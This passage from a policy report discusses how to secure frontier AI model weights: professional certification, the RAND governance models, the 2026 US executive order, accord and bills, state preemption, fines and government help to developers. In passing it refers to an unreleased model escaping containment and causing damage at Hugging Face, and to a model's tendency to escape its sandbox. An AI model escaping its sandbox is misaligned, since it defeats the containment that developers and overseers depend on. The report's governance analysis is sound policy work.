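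CREST, an industry body for security firms, launched a charter in July with nine principles and 73 signatories, about a tenth of CREST's members. Poireault (2026) reports in *New AI Security Charter Backed by Over 70 Cyber Firms* that signatories promise qualified staff will keep final oversight of any AI they use and can step in. The charter applies to security firms' own use of AI, not to frontier developers, but it has some bearing on those developers because outside firms such as Irregular run security tests on their models. CREST hopes that self-regulation will make laws "less necessary", although its chief executive also wants standards that outsiders can assess.

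The two big American computing societies set ethical rules for their individual members. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) tells members to build secure systems and work only within their competence, and the engineers' institute IEEE has similar rules. Neither code mentions frontier developers or requires a company to appoint anyone to be responsible for security, and people can work at an AI company without joining either society.

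ACM and IEEE have disagreed about compulsory licences. ACM opposed licensing software engineers in 1999 as premature, while IEEE-USA, IEEE's American policy arm, later helped create a national licensing exam. The exam ran from 2013 to 2019 and attracted only 81 candidates, so the examiners dropped it. Engineers had little reason to sit a hard exam because few employers or laws required the licence.

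### Responsibility inside OpenAI and under the EU's Code

The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, divides responsibility for severe risks, including theft of a model, into four roles. A board committee or independent body oversees how the company manages these risks. Executives who run research or products manage the risks that their departments create. At least one executive who does not run research or products supports and monitors them. Someone such as the head of internal audit checks that the arrangements work.

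OpenAI set out its chain of command in the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. A group of senior staff advises on whether safeguards are adequate, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, and a committee of the board can reverse it.

OpenAI's arrangement makes it clearer who decides, but that person also answers for the company's products and revenue. The EU's Code deals with that conflict better by requiring an executive outside the product side, though that executive only supports and monitors, and needn't have the power to stop anything. Neither document requires a professional qualification or sets a penalty for an individual. On 27 June, on-call staff far below any of these people made the decision that mattered, so a named officer would help only if such alerts reached the officer or a deputy within minutes.

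### Certificates and the merits

Several of these bodies would gain from a duty to employ qualified people. BCS awards chartered status, and ISC2 is preparing a certificate in AI security. The website menu above *Strengthening Trust Through Governance Decisions* (2026), an article in ISACA's journal, lists advanced credentials in AI audit, AI security management and AI risk. ISACA is adding another in AI governance, according to *AI Training Critical as Governance Challenges Grow* (Maundrill, 2026). ACCA's members could sell assurance. techUK's members have the opposite interest, since they would pay for all of this. These interests are a reason to judge the requirement for a named officer separately from the requirement for qualifications, though they don't make any of the bodies wrong.

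The case for a named officer is strong because the appointment costs little, staff know whom to call, and an executive who must sign for the company's security has a reason to find out where the copies of the model weights are. However, companies may use the officer as a scapegoat, or the officer may hide incidents out of fear.

Two American cases suggest how to limit that risk. In 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief of covering up a data breach. In 2023 the US securities regulator sued SolarWinds and its security chief over what the company had told investors about its security, but a judge threw out most of the case and the regulator dropped the rest in 2025. A law could similarly punish officers for concealment, false statements or clear neglect, but not just because an attacker got in. It should also hold the chief executive responsible if the officer asked for the means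 to do the job and didn't get them.

The case for a compulsory certificate is weaker. Registration does help professionals refuse improper orders, because they can cite a duty to an outside body. But AI model security has no agreed syllabus, and some of the people who know most about it have no certificate in it. Respondents to the British consultation, including techUK, also warned of a skills shortage, which a strict entry requirement would make worse at first.

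Certificates are most useful when a regulator has to judge thousands of people it can't meet. There are only five or ten frontier developers, so a regulator could interview each proposed security officer and reject unsuitable candidates, much as British regulators do with senior bank managers. Certificates make more sense for the larger number of auditors and testers who will check these companies' work, once the profession has agreed what auditors and testers need to know.

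## Who sets and enforces the rules

A duty to guard model weights achieves little unless somebody has the authority to set a standard, enough staff to check compliance and the power to penalize violations. No federal agency in the United States has all three for frontier AI. Industries such as nuclear power and health care have had security regulators for decades, and those regulators' successes and failures are evidence about what might work for AI.

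### What makes a security regime work

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, RAND, 2025) compares seven US security regimes, which cover chemical plants, nuclear power, the electricity grid, health records, payment cards, and two kinds of sensitive government information that contractors handle. It identifies four elements that a regime needs and finds that companies comply less when any of them is weak.

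A regime needs a body in charge with enough legal authority and staff. The electricity industry's reliability council ran a voluntary scheme for years, but some companies didn't fully comply because the council couldn't force them to. The health department had the authority to enforce medical-data rules but too few staff to do it. Its investigative staff for those rules shrank by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, and at one point it had only 60 investigators, while breaches and complaints rose substantially.

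It also needs clear security requirements that somebody keeps current. A government review found that the Department of Homeland Security hadn't updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade.

Someone other than the company has to verify compliance. The Pentagon used to let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity. In 2019, auditors examined a sample of contractors and found that some lacked multifactor authentication, a basic precaution. The Pentagon now requires many contractors to pass an outside assessment.

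Finally, a regime needs a way to enforce its requirements, such as fines, the loss of a licence or contract, or bad publicity. The US health department, for example, publishes a list of large data breaches known as the "wall of shame". Regulators usually give a company time to fix the problem before they penalise it.

A regime with all four elements can still lapse. The legal authority for the chemical-plant standards expired in 2023, so officials can no longer enforce them.

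There is little public data on how secure companies under these regimes are, so Mitch and colleagues couldn't determine which regime protects best. Relatively few of the 17 people they interviewed worked at AI companies at the time. Their findings are better evidence about why companies comply than about whether compliance stops attackers.

### RAND's four models for AI

The study turns these lessons into four models for securing frontier AI.

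Under government-enforced standards, Congress would turn CAISI into a regulator inside the Commerce Department. CAISI would set minimum controls at about SL3 for every covered developer and goals of up to SL4 for the riskiest models. It would inspect companies and have government specialists attack their systems. A company that failed would first get a repair plan, with perhaps 30 days to fix a critical flaw, and could then face fines or an order to stop training.

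Authorisation for federal use would work through the government's purchasing power and wouldn't need a new law. The White House budget office would extend FedRAMP, the scheme for approving cloud services, to AI developers. A developer that didn't meet its requirements would lose its government sales.

Under industry certification, a consortium of developers would set and enforce the rules. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to follow the rules, and a member that didn't could lose its certificate and have its failures published.

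Under self-regulation with government help, each company would choose its own security, while agencies offered standards, intelligence and technical assistance.

| Model | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | Heavy |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Light |
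| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Light |

The ratings are the researchers' judgments. Authorisation for federal use gets only "medium" for security, mainly because companies can opt out. But its sample requirements for models that handle secret material are equivalent to SL5, above the SL3 to SL4 of the government-enforced approach. No developer can reach SL5 yet, so an agency that applied these requirements as written couldn't use any frontier model for secret work.

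### Where the proposals of 2026 fit

The White House has so far chosen self-regulation with government help. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the director of the National Security Agency decide when a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that this section doesn't authorise mandatory licensing, and it sets no penalty for developers that decline.

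The 30-day period was a compromise. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The order imposes cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements on the government's access to a model, but no equivalent requirements on the copies the developer keeps.

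On 29 September Trump signed a voluntary accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX. The companies promised strong internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to review the auditor's reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) also lists protections against unintended access to systems, presumably in response to the summer's break-ins. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that a committee of about ten people would oversee it.

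OpenAI's June blueprint combines several of RAND's models. Its three parts are a national law that builds on the state laws, a stronger CAISI, and a wider programme to prepare society for attacks that use AI. The blueprint would require companies to protect unreleased weights against hackers and insiders, whereas the state laws hold them only to their own plans. CAISI would become a permanent body whose director reports to a cabinet-level official, with faster hiring and access to classified computers. Once CAISI had enough staff, the most capable models would need its evaluation before release. The blueprint would also ban federal use of unevaluated models, an idea taken from RAND's purchasing approach.

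Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have led talks on a bill closer to government-enforced standards. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a "duty of care" that would require companies to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). That would help with the weakness of "reasonable security" rules, because the company would have to show, before anything went wrong, that its precautions were adequate.

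The senators had published no text by mid-September. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that they disagreed about how far to go. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September.

| Measure | Who sets the security standard | Who enforces it | Penalty for developers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
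| Executive order | Each developer; the National Security Agency decides only which models are covered | Nobody | None | Signed 2 June |
| White House accord | Each developer | Nobody with legal power | None | Signed 29 September |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Congress, building on state laws | Not specified | "Enforceable consequences", with no amounts | Company proposal |
| Senate duty of care | Congress, as a general duty | The commerce secretary, who could demand proof | A blocked release | Talks stalled |

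Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill in June that seems to be the Great American AI Act. It would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft does too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

The FRONTIER Act is harder to classify because private verification organisations would do the ongoing checks, as in industry certification, but the largest developers couldn't opt out.

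Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, would also create binding law but would give the government less power than the Senate plan would. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the part on state laws.

None of these bills has become law. Any that haven't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

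### Voluntary or binding rules

The largest developers no longer all oppose regulation. OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules in September, and Anthropic even drafted some. Technology trade associations have been more hostile. The Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress lobbied against California's SB 53 in 2025. Trump's order also rejects "overly burdensome regulation".

The case for voluntary rules has some force because the standards are unfinished. Mitch and colleagues compared the 126 measures that RAND lists for SL2 to SL4 with five existing sets of standards and guidance. Several measures had no detailed standard at all, including limits on outgoing data and monitoring of how people use the weights. A law that fixed the details now might lock in an early guess. A security expert also told the researchers that binding rules can lead companies to do only what inspectors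 will check.

Companies may also share more information when cooperation is voluntary. A company that is unsure whether its defences work could ask an adviser for help, but it has a reason to keep quiet if that adviser can fine it.

The electricity industry's experience, however, is a reason not to rely on promises. After a huge blackout in 1965, the industry set up voluntary reliability rules, which some companies didn't fully follow. An even larger blackout in 2003 persuaded Congress to make such rules mandatory in 2005. Every company on the grid had an interest in avoiding blackouts, but each could save money by leaving the precautions to others. Frontier developers are in a similar position, except that they are also racing one another.

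Mitch and colleagues say that even industry-led regimes depended on government powers for enforcement. That is clearly true of electricity but less so of payment cards, because the card networks can punish a careless merchant through ordinary contracts, and a merchant that can't take cards is in serious trouble. AI developers depend on a few suppliers of chips and cloud computing, which could in theory refuse to serve a company without a security certificate. But they would be turning away some of their biggest customers, and competition authorities might object if the suppliers coordinated their refusals.

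On this evidence, Congress should make rules binding where good standards already exist, as they do for access controls and encrypted storage. Limits on outgoing data could start with voluntary trials, as long as someone is responsible for turning the results into a standard. The September accord itself acknowledges that it "may make sense to codify" its steps. A company that means to keep its promises would lose little if those promises became law, and would gain some assurance that its competitors had to keep theirs.

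### Advice or a power to block

Should a government that finds a model too dangerous be able to stop its release?

Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would evaluate a model and recommend safeguards but could not approve or block it. The developer would make that decision, publish the findings and explain its response. Under the Senate plan, the government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

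The difference between the Senate plan and Anthropic's draft matters most while a case is in court. If a case takes 60 days, the Senate plan would keep the model off the market throughout, costing the company two months of sales even if the government turns out to be wrong. Anthropic's draft would let customers use the model in the meantime, so the harm may already have happened if the government turns out to be right. A judge could shorten either period with a temporary order. "Imminent" would also be hard to prove for a security problem, because officials might know that a company's weights were badly guarded without knowing of any particular thief.

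Those who want CAISI only to advise can point to its inexperience. An overworked agency with the power to block models might delay harmless ones for months, or approve others it had no time to examine. A president could also use that power to reward friendly companies and punish critics, and CAISI staff were already reporting informally to a White House office in November. Publishing the advice gives it some weight, because a company that ignored a public warning would struggle to defend itself in court after an accident.

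OpenAI writes in its blueprint that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately determine the rules and safeguards, but it leaves the most important decision, whether to release a dangerous model, to the company that profits from it.

The main argument for a power to block is that some harm is too large to pay for afterwards. If a model helps to cause $100 billion in damage and its developer is worth $50 billion, the victims can recover at most half of what they lost. The developer therefore has less reason to be careful than if it had to pay for all the damage. And once the developer has published the model's weights, nobody can withdraw them.

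A power to block releases comes too late for security, though. Thieves can take the weights during training, and the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was one OpenAI never meant to release. Under RAND's government-enforced model, the regulator would have the more useful power to halt training, as well as deployment, until the company had fixed a critical security problem. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can likewise suspend a plant's licence.

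A power to suspend work over a security failure would also be easier to use fairly than a power to judge whether a model is too dangerous. An inspector can show a court that a company has left copies of its weights unguarded, and the company can end the suspension by guarding them. Experts might argue for months about whether a model is too dangerous to sell. Congress could therefore first grant the power to suspend work, with a quick appeal to a judge, and decide whether to grant a power over releases once CAISI has more experience.

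### Federal law and the states

Preemption means that a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. Congress can make a federal rule a ceiling, so that states may not require more, or a floor that states may exceed.

Some federal security rules in the United States prevent states from setting stricter ones, while others allow it. Only the federal government regulates the radiation safety of nuclear plants, and when Minnesota tried in the early 1970s to impose stricter limits on radioactive releases, the federal courts stopped it. Federal rules on the privacy of health records leave stricter state laws in place. The federal law on chemical-plant security also let states go further unless their rules actually conflicted with it.

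OpenAI wants what it calls "reverse federalism", in which the states try out rules, Congress adopts the ones they agree on, and federal law then replaces state laws on the same frontier risks. The Senate plan and Anthropic's draft would also override state laws to some extent. The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued in 2025 that many state AI bills might violate the Constitution by burdening commerce between states. It wants Congress to regulate how companies develop models and the states to police harmful uses within their borders. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

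A ceiling makes some sense for model security. A company protects one set of weights for the whole country, so it can't give them stronger protection just for customers in Illinois. If two states demanded incompatible controls, the company might be unable to obey both. Even compatible rules take up the time of security staff, who have to explain the same defences to several agencies.

The state laws hardly conflict so far. They differ mainly in their reporting deadlines and in Illinois's audit requirement, and none requires a particular security control. More conflicts could arise if New York's financial regulator writes detailed rules or other states pass laws.

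Defenders of state laws can also argue that the states acted while Congress didn't. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. If the ban had passed, it could have blocked all three frontier AI laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects to copying SB 53 into federal law because it considers the act too weak and too hard to update. If Congress adopted the act and barred states from going further, no state could correct the act's definition of an incident, which includes a theft of model weights only if somebody is hurt.

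The House draft is a middle course because its ban would end after three years. If the ban took effect on 1 January 2027 and covered Illinois's act, the state couldn't require its first yearly audits until 2030, instead of 2028 as planned. That delay would do little harm if strong federal duties replaced the state's, but much more if Congress spent the three years negotiating.

The best solution may be for federal law to preempt a state duty only once a federal agency has issued an equivalent rule and has the staff to enforce it. The state duty would revive if the federal rule expired. The state laws already do something similar for incident reports, letting officials accept a substantially equivalent federal standard. The revival clause matters because federal authority can expire, as it did for the chemical-plant regime. Plants in states without their own rules then no longer had to meet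 any security standard of this kind.

### Fines and enforcement powers

For now, enforcement depends on the laws that states and the European Union have already passed.

| Law | Enforcer | Highest fine | Can enforce from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Attorney general, with an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 1 January 2027 |
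| Illinois SB 315 | Attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3 percent of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2026 |

The EU's fines can be much larger. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the EU's limit of 3 percent is $600 million, while California's limit for one violation is $1 million. New York's legislature first approved fines of up to $10 million and $30 million, then cut them to $1 million and $3 million when it aligned the act with California's.

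A company won't spend $60 million a year on security staff to avoid a $1 million fine. But the total could be higher if a court treated each failure as a separate violation. For example, if a company promised to guard every checkpoint but left 50 unguarded, California could seek up to $50 million, rather than the $1 million it could seek if all 50 counted as one violation.

California's penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that fails to report an incident faces no fine under the act.

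RAND's sample penalties lie between the American and European ones. For a systemic security failure or wilful neglect, they start at $10 million and might grow by $5 million a day until the company fixes the problem, up to a limit of perhaps 2 percent of yearly revenue. A company with $20 billion in revenue would reach its limit, $400 million, after 78 days. A daily fine suits security failures because the company saves money by acting quickly. But a company with $500 million in revenue would reach its $10 million limit at once, so the daily fines would add no pressure.

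Besides imposing fines, the European Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, require a provider to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or recall a model. SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines and gives no state agency the power to order a repair or halt a training run.

Regulators have had little time to use these powers. New York and Illinois can't act before January, and the European Commission has had its powers for only four months. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over the July break-in, but SB 53 didn't require the company to report that event. The case may therefore show more about what a state can do about a containment failure than about how well the reporting rules work.

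### What companies want from government

Developers argue that they can't stop foreign intelligence services without help from their own government. They want the government to provide information about threats, checks on staff, tests of their defences and legal protection when they share what they know.

Intelligence agencies may know that a foreign state is targeting a company long before the company notices. Anthropic has asked for regular contact with these agencies through classified and unclassified channels, and for faster security clearances. Clearances allow detailed briefings, but a cleared employee can't share the secrets with colleagues, and the company needs a secure room to discuss them. Agencies can instead write a short declassified version that leaves out how they learned of the threat.

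An industry expert told Mitch and colleagues that the government shares too many technical details, which companies can often get elsewhere, and too few assessments that would help executives decide how much to spend on security. Other interviewees complained that companies have to deal with too many agencies. The researchers recommend a single point of contact, but note that more information can make things worse if a security team is too busy to read it.

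The government could vet staff through full clearance investigations, which are open only to US citizens. It could also run a narrower check for links to foreign intelligence services and leave the hiring decision to the company. The narrower check might cover foreign researchers, but it would need new legal authority. The simplest option is to compare names with security databases and return a pass or a fail. When chemical plants had to do this, the screening found at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism. But an innocent person could lose a job because of an outdated entry.

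Government penetration testers can imitate foreign intelligence services more closely than most private firms because they can use classified information about those services' methods. They can also take longer. In one test, a team from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, spent about eight months attacking a federal agency, while a commercial test usually lasts two or three months. CISA and the National Security Agency already offer these tests free to some private companies, and Mitch and colleagues suggest extending them to AI developers. But the government's teams are understaffed, and CISA lost some of its testers to cuts in early 2025.

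OpenAI's blueprint also calls for "legal certainty" so that developers can exchange threat intelligence and lessons from incidents. Competitors that share information risk breaking antitrust law, and a company that describes its own failures may expose itself to lawsuits. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives some protection against both risks. It was originally due to expire in September 2025, and the June House draft would extend it through the 2035 fiscal year, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Mitch and colleagues want Congress to state explicitly that the act covers AI developers and flaws peculiar to AI. The act easily covers a flaw in a server's software, but it may not cover a model's tendency to escape from its sandbox.

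Civil-liberties groups have long distrusted this kind of exchange. EFF and the American Civil Liberties Union opposed the 2015 act because they feared that companies would hand personal data to intelligence agencies. That worry is greater with AI companies because people tell chatbots about their health, marriages and politics. A new law could limit the protection to technical details, such as malicious code and network addresses, and require companies to remove customers' conversations before sharing.

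Some companies may be reluctant to let government testers into their networks. Doing so exposes trade secrets and customers' data, and the companies may worry that any flaw the testers find will lead to more regulation. Mitch and colleagues therefore suggest starting with exercises in which the testers work openly alongside a company's defenders.

The researchers also doubt that help is enough without binding standards, and rate that approach "low" for both security and compliance. The 20 organisations that wrote to the Senate in September want binding federal standards too. Taxpayers would get more from public help if it came with conditions. The government could offer free testing and classified briefings to developers that meet a minimum level of security, and require them to fix serious flaws by a deadline. A careless company might then refuse testing to avoid having to fix its flaws,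 so Congress would have to make testing compulsory for the developers whose models are most worth stealing.
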